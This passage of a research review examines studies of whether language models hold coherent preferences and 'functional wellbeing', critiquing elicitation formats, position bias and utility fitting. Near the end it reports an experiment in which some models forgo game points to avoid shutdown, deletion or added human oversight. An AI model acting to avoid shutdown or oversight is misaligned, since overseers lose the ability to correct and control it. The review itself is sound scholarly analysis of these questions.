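Ren and colleagues tested 56 models for what they call functional wellbeing, the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes their main procedure. The researchers gave a model two conversation transcripts, formatted as if it had been the assistant in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted a Thurstonian utility function to the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for states of the world. Separately, they showed the model one transcript at a time and asked it to rate its happiness from 1 to 7.

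Larger models made more coherent comparisons, and their ratings agreed more closely with the fitted utilities. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47. This is moderate agreement, with one measure accounting for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other.

Agreement would rise if larger models had a single, increasingly definite scale of good and bad. It would also rise if they answered with less noise, since noise hides agreement between measures as it does between models. The two questions also share a key word, so a model that has learned which conversations people would call happy can give matching answers to both.

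The researchers' experiments with images give stronger evidence that the measures have a common source. Using only a model's forced choices, they adjusted the pixels of an image until the model preferred it to almost anything else. People see only coloured noise in these images. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, reports that the models' happiness ratings rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 after exposure to such images, and that their free text became more positive. Raising one measure therefore raised the others, which a correlation alone could not show. However, the models described the images as kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman with a laughing baby. If a model takes an image to show kittens, we would expect it to answer almost any question about the image cheerfully.

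Two other tests gave the models' choices consequences. In one, a model could end a conversation by calling a special function. Models tended to end conversations with low fitted utilities more often, but Williams notes that the link was much stronger in some models than in others. He also suggests that a model could have learned which requests are inappropriate, which could explain both why it ends conversations containing them and why it reports that those conversations made it sad.

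In the other test, a model chose repeatedly among four unlabelled options, each leading to a different kind of image. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked the option with the optimized images 61 per cent of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version picked it 82 per cent of the time. Chance would give 25 per cent. The larger model may have had a stronger preference, or it may have learned faster which option led to which images.

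In every family the researchers compared, the larger model also appeared less happy than the smaller one, though this trend is harder to interpret. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, quotes Ren's suggestion that larger models may register rudeness more acutely and find tedious tasks more boring. But the Center for AI Safety defines its happiness index as the share of interactions that are not "confidently negative" for the model. A small model with noisy answers could score well simply because few of its negative results are confident.

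Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found far less agreement between measures. Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, in five question formats. These included a forced choice, a direct question about exchange rates, and a request that the model predict its own choice. Only five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. Among those five, 87.6 per cent of the variation that distinguished one model's ranking of the outcomes from another's depended on the format, and only 12.4 per cent held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share exceeded 36.5 per cent only one time in twenty.

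Both findings can be true. Ren and colleagues correlated the measures within each model, so anything the models have in common counts as agreement. For example, several formats might all place jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to get around a model's safety rules, near the bottom for every model. Hung's calculation excludes these shared judgments and measures only how the models differ. Every format could show that all models rank jailbreaks low, yet the formats could still give different results for which model ranks them lowest. Hung's outcomes also cover only how the models themselves are treated. Five models are too few to show whether the format matters less as capability rises.

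### Feelings, preferences or a role?

Williams accepts that the models' answers are systematic and that internal states correspond to them. Ren and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of twelve open models, and the probes predicted 82.9 per cent of the models' comparisons, almost as many as the utilities fitted to those comparisons (84.6 per cent). Williams objects that this evidence does not single out states that work like pleasure and pain, because it would also appear if the models had preferences without feelings, judged some conversations better than others, or played a character who had feelings. The researchers' question may even prompt role-play, because it presupposes that the model can be happy or sad. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they also did not alter the activations to check whether the models use the information the probes detected when choosing.

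Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised a similar doubt with Gioino, that the system might be representing what a helpful assistant would feel in the situation. The researchers concede that training could have taught models to sound distressed or grateful.

This objection does more damage to claims about feelings than to claims about coherence. Even if the models have preferences but no feelings, closer agreement between the measures could still mean that those preferences are becoming more coherent. The possibility of role-play is harder to dismiss. An actor who knows a character well will answer related questions about that character's tastes consistently, and a more capable model may just be a better actor. The agreement would then reflect how well the model maintains the assistant persona, and would not establish whether the persona's tastes guide what the model does outside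 such questions.

### The same trend or a narrower one?

Wang and colleagues retested two of the patterns from 2025, fewer cycles and firmer choices, and found both on everyday tasks, which are very different from earlier options such as kayaks and asteroid impacts. Their replication is also more independent than *AI Wellbeing*, five of whose researchers had worked on *Utility Engineering*. But they did not test whether models value lotteries at the average of their prizes or value some things as means to others. The earlier results on these two questions came closest to showing a system of values rather than a steady ranking. Wang and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

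The trend that has held is therefore narrower than the one announced in 2025. More capable models choose more consistently between tasks and between conversations, though they also tend to be newer and to reason before they answer. Some of the improvement probably comes from weaker position bias.

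## How much of the coherence comes from the way the questions are asked?

A forced choice gives a model two options and doesn't let it call them equal, so some of the coherence in its answers could come from the format. Researchers who varied the format found that a model's broad ranking of outcomes usually stays the same when the wording changes. How firmly it chooses, and how it ranks outcomes it values about equally, depend much more on which answers the question allows.

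### Does "always A" mean indifference?

In early experiments, Mazeika and colleagues noticed that some models kept choosing the same letter, "A" or "B", after the researchers had swapped the two outcomes. Larger models did this less often but did not stop entirely. When they had no clear preference between the outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". In one example, the researchers offered GPT-4o a sum of money or a car. The table shows what their method would record if the model repeated its answer ten times in each order.

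| Money on offer | Money chosen when listed first | Money chosen when listed second | Total | Recorded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| $3,000 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
| $10,000 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 1 |

At $3,000, GPT-4o answers "A" whether option A is the money or the car. A researcher who always listed the money first would conclude that the model prefers the money, and always listing the car first would reverse that conclusion.

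Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as indifference. A model that must pick one of two equally good options can do so by always giving the same letter. GPT-4o took the car when the sum fell to $1,000 and the money when it rose to $10,000, so it was responding to the content of the options. The researchers also fitted utilities with and without averaging over the two orders, and averaging gave markedly higher held-out accuracy across a wide range of models. In the conference version, they add that position bias does no harm as long as accuracy is high after averaging.

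But a better fit doesn't show that the model is indifferent. A model that slightly prefers the car to $3,000 would give exactly the answers in the table if its habit of answering "A" outweighed any slight preference. Averaging would improve the fit for this model too, while erasing a real preference. It would also be odd to call a weak model indifferent between a kayak and an asteroid impact if it answers "A" throughout because it can't connect the letters with the descriptions.

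Testing sums that are closer together would help to separate these cases. Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $2,500, $3,000 and $3,500. If it were indifferent between the car and each of these sums, and its preferences were coherent, it would also have to be indifferent between $2,500 and $3,500, which is hard to believe. The same answers across a wide range of sums would therefore suggest a habit of answering "A" that overrides weak preferences, or a gap in the preferences. The published example includes only three sums, so it doesn't show how wide the range is.

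Averaging also makes real preferences look weaker. Suppose a model would choose the car 73 per cent of the time without position bias, but has a bias that multiplies the odds of its favoured position by 20. It will choose the car 98 per cent of the time when the car is in that position and 12 per cent of the time when it is in the other, for an average of 55 per cent. The model still appears to prefer the car, but much less strongly. When position bias fades in more capable models, their measured decisiveness will therefore rise even if their preferences stay the same.

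### Other words, other languages

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities stay similar under changes that shouldn't affect them. They translated the questions from English into six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean. They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also put the questions after long software engineering logs to see whether the utilities drifted. In each test they fitted a separate set of utilities to each variant and correlated the sets. The correlations were all high, and far higher than those with randomly generated utilities.

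These checks make it unlikely that the ranking is an accident of one phrasing. But the researchers ran them only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the checks can't show that weaker models' answers are equally robust. If changing the labels or language affects weak models' answers more, then coherence rises with capability partly because stronger models are less sensitive to format. Every variant also forced the model to choose, so the checks don't show how much of the coherence depends on that.

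A high correlation between two whole rankings can hide many reversals. If the utilities follow a bell curve in both versions, then

share of pairs in opposite order = arccos(r)/π

where r is the correlation. At r = 0.9 the two versions disagree about 14 per cent of pairs, and at r = 0.98 about 6 per cent. With 500 outcomes, 6 per cent is nearly 8,000 pairs. Most of them are pairs of outcomes with similar utilities, so a claim about a fine distinction, such as which of two countries' citizens a model values more, needs better support than a high overall correlation.

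*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study that repeats work from political science, found that swapping the order of the two options changed the winner in 8.5 to 8.8 per cent of comparisons, although the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982. Chance explains few of these changes, because repeating identical questions changed the winner only 1.4 per cent of the time. The model leaned towards the second option in one task and had almost no overall lean in another, so a single correction for position bias might not suit every kind of question.

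Newer models also give similar rankings when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between pairs drawn from 200 films. They asked four of the models which film they preferred, which they liked more, and which was closer to their taste. For each of these models, the rankings from the three wordings had an average correlation of 0.84 to 0.88. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the same wording, the averages across all eight models ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. Rewording the question therefore changed the rankings only slightly more than repeating it did.

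When Jee and Shaw asked the four models which film they would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. This isn't a sign of incoherence, since a person who loves slow black-and-white dramas may still recommend a blockbuster to strangers. But a few words can easily turn one question into another, so a utility function fitted to answers about preference may be a poor guide to what the same model recommends.

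### What do cultural surveys add?

Some researchers give language models opinion surveys to find out which culture's values the models share. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the results are unreliable. They tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The first test was of stability, meaning that changes of format shouldn't change the answers. It used 180 questions from international surveys, with the order of the answer options reversed and with models replying with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries, which measures how far a country typically is from the average.

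In a less direct test of stability, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models to judge 600 pairs. The models gave more extreme ratings when they compared two letters than when they rated each one separately. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) for three of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also had a significant effect on three of the six.

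Khan and colleagues next tested extrapolability, the assumption that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The models answered a 24-question survey as if they came from each of 65 countries. The researchers grouped the countries by all six cultural dimensions, then by smaller sets of them. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping barely better than chance. The same was true of human survey data, so this result is more a reason for caution about cultural dimensions than evidence of a failing specific to language models.

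The last test measured steerability, which is how well a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given country would. With a prompt from earlier research, the distance between the models' answers and human answers was on average 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. Optimizing the prompt automatically reduced the ratio to 1.94.

The stability results are the most relevant to utility fitting, because fitted utilities also depend on answers in a particular format. They don't fully apply, though, since Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, which cancels some of the shifts that Khan and colleagues measured. The extrapolability results are also relevant. Held-out accuracy only tests new pairs of the same 500 outcomes, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the utilities would predict choices about new subjects or in a new format. The steerability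 results matter least, because a model that imitates Brazilians badly may still have stable preferences when it isn't asked to imitate anyone, although those preferences may belong to its default persona.

### What happens when a model can say "equal"?

Khan and colleagues then retested a finding from *Utility Engineering*, which had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They had GPT-4o compare the same eleven countries in pairs, in both orders and three times each. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all eleven countries scored exactly 0.50.

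Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers are largely constructed in response to the format. That goes a little too far. If GPT-4o had been indifferent and had broken ties by letter or at random, averaging over both directions would have put every country near the midpoint on the four-point scale as well. Unless the differences were sampling noise, something about the countries moved the answers. Mazeika and colleagues had themselves remarked that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright, so the two groups disagree less about how GPT-4o behaves than about which of its answers to believe. (What a question about saved lives measures is a further dispute.)

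The neutral answers undermine the idea that a firm choice reveals a strong preference. A model whose answers contain little randomness will choose the same option twenty times out of twenty even if it prefers that option only slightly. If the preference disappears when the model is allowed to answer "No preference", it may be very slight, or the model may have learned not to express it. A forced choice gives the same result in both cases.

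A model can consistently favour one option even when it describes its choice as random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available models for bias concerning gender, race and religion. Sometimes a model described its choice as random both before and after the researchers swapped the options. In such cases, random picks would have favoured the same group in both orders about half the time. On one set of questions about gender stereotypes, the ten main models did so between 59 and 82 per cent of the time. Consistent tie-breaking of this kind could produce a coherent ranking even when a model has no real preference among the things ranked.

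Marcuzzi and colleagues also added the option "Prefer not to answer". They report that the remaining choices stayed about as skewed as before. Their figures for gender support this where models seldom declined. But on BBQ, a benchmark that asks about people without giving enough information for an answer, models declined 80 to 99.7 per cent of the time, and the skew in the remaining answers fell by more than five percentage points in nine of the ten main models. The neutral option therefore sometimes removes much of the apparent preference and sometimes hardly any.

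Whether preferences become firmer as models grow can also depend on whether the question asks for a comparison. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked about one group at a time, with questions like whether a school should hire Mary, most models showed little bias on three of the five main benchmarks. When they asked which of two people the school should hire, the same models showed clear preferences. For gender, these preferences grew significantly with model size on three of the five benchmarks, but on only one when the researchers asked about each group separately. When models reasoned before answering, their preferences in comparisons were stronger and varied less across 54 versions of the prompt.

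The format can also decide whether a link with capability appears at all. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas where those values conflict. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", between 48 and 100 per cent of their answers about the values were neutral. The researchers ranked the values using only the decisive answers and measured how well each model's two rankings agreed. For the 16 models with a published capability score, they compared that agreement with capability:

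| Neutral answers allowed | Rank correlation between capability and agreement |
|---|---|
| Never | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Only when comparing values | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| In both tasks | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

Allowing neutral answers about values probably helped by removing weak comparisons that had added noise to the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, many models gave so few decisive answers that little remained to rank, so the low correlation in the last row doesn't prove that capable models lack preferences. But the positive trend appears under only one of the three formats, and even there the ordinary linear correlation (0.42) could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

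A neutral option is also an imperfect measure, because models differ in how readily they choose one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems with a "none of the above" option. No model chose it when a valid answer existed, but when none did, GPT-5.2 chose it 61 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3 per cent. A model that rarely says "equal" may therefore have firm preferences, or it may just be reluctant to choose a neutral option. In the same paper, GPT-5.2's free-form answers differed significantly from its multiple-choice answers in 10 of 20 comparisons on other questions, where the available information left the preference undetermined.

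### What would a sound elicitation include?

Researchers should still ask every question in both orders, but before averaging the results they should report how many choices change with the order. They could also estimate position bias as a separate term in the utility model, as Wang and colleagues did when they measured preference strength among tasks. This would keep researchers from mistaking a strong position bias for indifference.

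Models should be able to answer "equal" and "I can't compare these" separately, since only the second answer leaves a gap in the preferences. Researchers could then make the model choose between the same outcomes. If it picks a side only when forced, they should record a lean rather than a settled preference. When a model calls two options equal, researchers could also make one of them slightly but clearly better. If the model still calls them equal, its first answer probably didn't express indifference.

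The most informative test would fit utilities to a model's answers in one format and use them to predict its choices in another, with different wording, labels and amount of reasoning allowed. If held-out accuracy were 92 per cent within a format but 75 per cent across formats, the gap would show how much of the apparent coherence depends on the format. Researchers would need to run the same test on weak models to tell whether capable models have better-ordered preferences or are just harder to confuse.

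Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their analyses in advance and try to overturn their own results by changing the method. Jee and Shaw took a step towards this by setting minimum stability scores before they analysed their data. Testing many formats with 500 outcomes would require a lot of answers, but 50 outcomes would need only about a sixteenth as many under the sampling rule in *Utility Engineering*. Researchers could then test fifteen formats with fewer answers than one format needs with 500 outcomes.

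## Do the preferences stay coherent under stricter tests?

A utility function that describes a fixed set of choices is weak evidence that an agent has values, because researchers can fit one to almost any such set. Suppose someone chooses a kayak over $500, $500 over a tent, and the tent over the kayak. We can remove this cycle by counting a kayak offered against money as a different outcome from a kayak offered against a tent. A utility function can then fit all three choices, but it no longer predicts what the person will choose next.

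Testing on held-out pairs only partly addresses this objection, because those pairs contain the same 500 outcomes as the pairs used for fitting. A harder test would change the outcomes in a way that should predictably affect the choices.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar designed such a test using an idea from the philosopher Caspar Hare. If an agent prefers A to B, and A+ has more of whatever makes A good, the agent should normally prefer A+ to B too. An agent that picks B over A+ has a preference cycle, because it prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+.

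### Seven steps of happiness

The researchers started with the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and dropped those that can't vary by degree, such as a law passing. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome, forming a seven-step ladder for each. After several checks, 100 ladders remained.

The middle step of one ladder in *Incoherent Values?* is "A human is happy for ten minutes." On the lowest step, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and on the highest, they feel more intense happiness than ever before.

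Models compared the steps of each ladder with one another. They also compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, answering 20 times per pair, ten in each order. Each ladder has a curve of seven win rates for each statement, which makes 3,000 curves per model. The researchers call a curve strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows two invented curves for the happiness ladder against one of the actual statements, that an alligator is saved from death.

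| Step | Times chosen over the alligator, first curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (faint contentment) | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 2 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 4 (happy) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 5 (notably strong happiness) | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 6 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 7 (happier than ever before) | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The first curve passes, but the second fails because the model chose strong happiness less often than ordinary happiness, and any dip means failure. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's real curve for this pair dipped twice, between steps 3 and 4 and between steps 6 and 7.

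When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, but only 59.5 per cent of the curves were strictly monotonic. These averages cover ten models, six of which the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of strictly monotonic curves, at 80.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are.

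### Is strict monotonicity a good measure?

The 97.3 per cent figure counts single answers, while the 59.5 per cent figure requires seven win rates to be in order. If we score the comparisons within ladders in the same all-or-nothing way, models get every answer right in only 817 of 1,500 cases, or 54 per cent. That standard is harsh because a ladder involves 42 answers, so even a small error rate leads to at least one mistake in many cases.

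Random variation in a model's answers can also make a curve fail. If the win rates in the first curve were a model's true probabilities and each answer were independent, a curve based on twenty answers per step would have a dip more than half the time, even though the underlying preferences are perfectly ordered.

The researchers avoided most of this variation by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt. But twenty answers then carry little more information than two, one for each order, and a whole curve depends on about 14 distinct answers. If 3 per cent of these went against an otherwise perfect ranking, up to 35 per cent of curves would fail. The researchers describe ways to check whether a dip is larger than chance would produce, such as resampling the answers, but report no results from these checks.

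A flat curve, on the other hand, always passes, so a program that always answers "A" would get a perfect score. A flat curve can also be reasonable. For example, a model that would rather save a species than give anyone ten minutes of happiness, however intense, should choose the species every time. But a flat curve doesn't show that the model responds to the property the ladder varies.

A dip also doesn't always create a cycle. If a model chose step 6 over the alligator 18 times and step 7 over the alligator only 15 times, it would still prefer both steps to the alligator. It would be oddly less sure about the better outcome, but nobody could use its choices as a money pump.

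The researchers therefore added some looser tests. One fits the closest curve that only rises or only falls, and measures how much of the variation in the win rates that curve accounts for. The failing curve in the table would score 0.997 out of 1, and the average across models was 0.932, so reversals are usually small compared with the overall movement. However, a curve that fell steadily would also score 1.

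The Jonckheere-Terpstra test, which checks specifically for a rise, found one in 77.2 per cent of curves. However, it treats near-identical repeated answers as independent evidence, which makes weak trends look more certain than they are. The results also show how much flat curves affect the strict monotonicity scores. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score for strict monotonicity but the lowest share of curves with a detectable rise, at 58.0 per cent, so at least 22 per cent of its curves must have passed the strict monotonicity test without a detectable rise.

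The last test most directly addresses the objection that it is easy to fit a formula to data. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the combinations of step and statement, and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by how often the formula gave a higher probability to a trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome than to one in which it didn't, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The formula scored 91.8 per cent on average, compared with 66.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the step numbers. The models' preferences therefore extend to new versions of an outcome, with some exceptions.

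### Who checked the ladders?

A dip is evidence of incoherence only if the higher step is better. Human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision, but the final checks were done by another model, GPT-5.5, and the researchers kept only ladders whose seven steps it put in the intended order. This makes the order more trustworthy, but the high accuracy within ladders is also partly a result of this selection, especially for models closely related to GPT-5.5.

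GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 9 clearly passed this check, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check, so most of the final ladders may vary more than the intended property. In the happiness ladder, for example, the middle step is a short, plain sentence from the original list, while Opus wrote the longer steps around it. A dip at that point could be a reaction to the style.

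The scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models averaged 38 per cent on personal freedom, 40 per cent on religion and 68 per cent on life and species. With reasoning, the averages were 39, 43 and 89 per cent. The researchers suggest that models reproduce real disagreements about freedom and religion in their training text, and argue that noise would have affected all subjects equally. But noise mostly reverses close choices, and some subjects will produce more of those than others, so its effects would be unequal too. The test also included only three ladders on personal freedom and one on religion.

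### Does the ladder study refute the scale trend?

The table shows the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Strictly monotonic, without reasoning | With reasoning | Detectable rise, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
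| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best in both settings. The smallest model with reasoning also beat the largest without it, so the researchers conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. They suspect that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

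The study did not find that coherence rises with size, but three models are too few to establish a trend or rule one out, and they may differ in training as well as size. On the simpler task of comparing two steps of the same ladder, accuracy rose with size, from 95.8 to 98.4 to 99.0 per cent without reasoning. Comparisons across families give more reason to doubt that scale helps. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, both small and without a reasoning mode, had 60.0 and 58.2 per cent of their curves in order, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But the study did not compare coherence with any measure of capability, whereas Mazeika and colleagues did so across a much wider range of models. Its results are stronger evidence against the idea that the most capable models' preferences are already close to perfectly ordered.

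The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models, but it reduced the share of curves with a detectable rise in all six, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. For example, a model that reasons first might decide that an animal's life outweighs any ten minutes of happiness, and then choose the animal at every step. Those choices would be coherent, but they wouldn't show that the model had learned to put the steps in order.

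The GPT-5.4 models' reasoning was also brief. The researchers capped these models' output at 150 to 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. The researchers also used a different prompt when reasoning was on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### One noisy ranking or several?

Small errors around a single ranking can produce both dips and cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether such errors could fully explain the inconsistencies. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items in pairs in each of four tasks. Two tasks required judgments about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The other two required factual comparisons of the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The models saw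 each pair in both orders and under four versions of the instructions.

Suppose a model gives each item one score and adds the same kind of noise to every score. If it chooses x over y 60 per cent of the time and y over z 80 per cent of the time, it must choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. This rule, called strong stochastic transitivity, is stricter than a ban on cycles. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations were larger than a single noisy ranking would produce. They remained when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so position bias cannot explain them. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

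This result doesn't rule out the version of the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0, and variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. Then x beats y 54 per cent of the time, y beats z 92 per cent and x beats z only 72 per cent. This breaks the rule even though the mean utilities give a single ranking. But uneven noise can't explain a firm cycle like the one with the athlete, because in any Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean wins more often.

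Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. If a third of its answers follow the ranking A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then A beats B in two thirds of the answers, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. The combined answers form a cycle even though none of the rankings contains one. Voters with consistent preferences can produce a cyclic majority in the same way, which is called Condorcet's paradox.

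To test the idea, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, each with its own weight and probability of answering at random. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. They also calculated an effective number of rankings, which gives little weight to rare ones. For the pedestrian dilemmas, it was 1.9 for Gemma 3 12B and 1.0 for the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B, which consistently protected children and pregnant women. For jokes, it was 1.0 for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger. Two models are too few to establish whether larger models have fewer rankings, but the answer evidently depends on the task.

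A model whose answers fit several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked the 50 cities by population, two of its fitted rankings put Denver third, while the one with the most weight put it 41st. The model seems confused about a fact here, and confusion about the items could produce the same pattern in moral choices.

The proposal doesn't explain all the inconsistencies either. Gemma 4 31B still broke the stochastic rule in the pedestrian dilemmas, although the researchers found only one ranking there. The model may weigh different features in different comparisons, as someone choosing between cars might. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise correlated across comparisons.

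### Do the amounts add up?

A utility function fitted to choices ranks outcomes and also implies how much better one is than another. A model can rank everything consistently and still give contradictory amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the amounts in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The study therefore concerns models' judgments of someone else's preferences, but it raises the same question of whether one utility function can fit all the answers.

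The researchers asked for the amounts in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single item, and they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If x and y are two items with prices p and q, the answer to the second question should be

price change for y = (value of y − q) − (value of x − p)

Suppose a model values flight x at $500 and flight y at $450, and the tickets cost $360 and $220. Flight x is then worth $140 more than its price and flight y $230 more, so the price of y would have to rise by $90 to make the two equally good choices. If the model answers $40 when asked directly for that increase, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

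Each model answered 300 such questions 15 times, in nine groups that combined three kinds of item with three descriptions of a person. For five of the six models, no utility function could fit the answers in any of the nine groups, even after allowing for random variation. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true in only four groups. But Qwen also had the largest errors on hotels, so its answers probably varied too much for 15 repetitions to establish a contradiction.

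The best-fitting utility function left a typical error of 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. The order of preference was much more consistent. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking produced clear preferences for opposite offers in only 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons. The errors in the amounts are a reason for caution about exchange rates, which depend on the amounts and not just the order.

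Capability may help, since the three proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, had smaller errors than the three open ones on apartments and hotels, though not consistently on flights. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's stated willingness to pay also depends on the wording. Their calculation also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the person, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget.

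### Would a model give up points to avoid deletion?

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested another kind of coherence, whether models can trade one good against another as the stakes change. They told eight models to score as many points as possible in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought the model a penalty, such as less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times.

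If a model has preferences about both points and deletion, it should take the three points at low levels of the deletion scenario and stop taking them at some higher level. The researchers counted a response as coherent if the model's choices changed smoothly or switched once, and the change was large enough. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario met this standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, accepted the lower levels of the deletion scenario and refused from about the middle of the scale. Claude Opus 4.1 refused at any level above zero. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 combinations and only a weak one in the remaining 17.

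Those numbers may understate how coherent the models are. A model that takes three points whatever the downside has no cycles in its preferences, and it is following the instruction to maximize points. Its unchanging choice would pass the ladder test but counts as a failure here. The result shows that many models don't weigh these downsides against points, but it doesn't show that their preferences contradict one another.

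The label "weak" is misleading too. As restrictions on its capabilities grew, Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking three points to never taking them, but the researchers classed this as weak because the change didn't follow any of the approved shapes. With 50 answers per level, a small reversal anywhere on the scale can be enough for a result to be classed as weak.

The results only partly support a link between capability and making trade-offs. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no trade-offs, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro showed one in every scenario. In OpenAI's series, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed none and GPT-4o showed one in each of the six scenarios, but GPT-5 showed one in only three.

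A model might also avoid shutdown just to collect more points later. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore repeated the scenarios with a note that this was the final round. The models' choices did not change in the pattern the researchers would expect from a model that only maximized points.

### Can we separate preferences from mistakes?

An agent can act against its own preferences because it plans badly or makes mistakes, and this would count as incoherence in most of the tests above. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and mistakes together. Three models of about 30 billion parameters played games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one game, players could pay into a shared fund, in another they had to contribute enough to avoid a possible loss, and in the third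 they drew on a resource that could run out.

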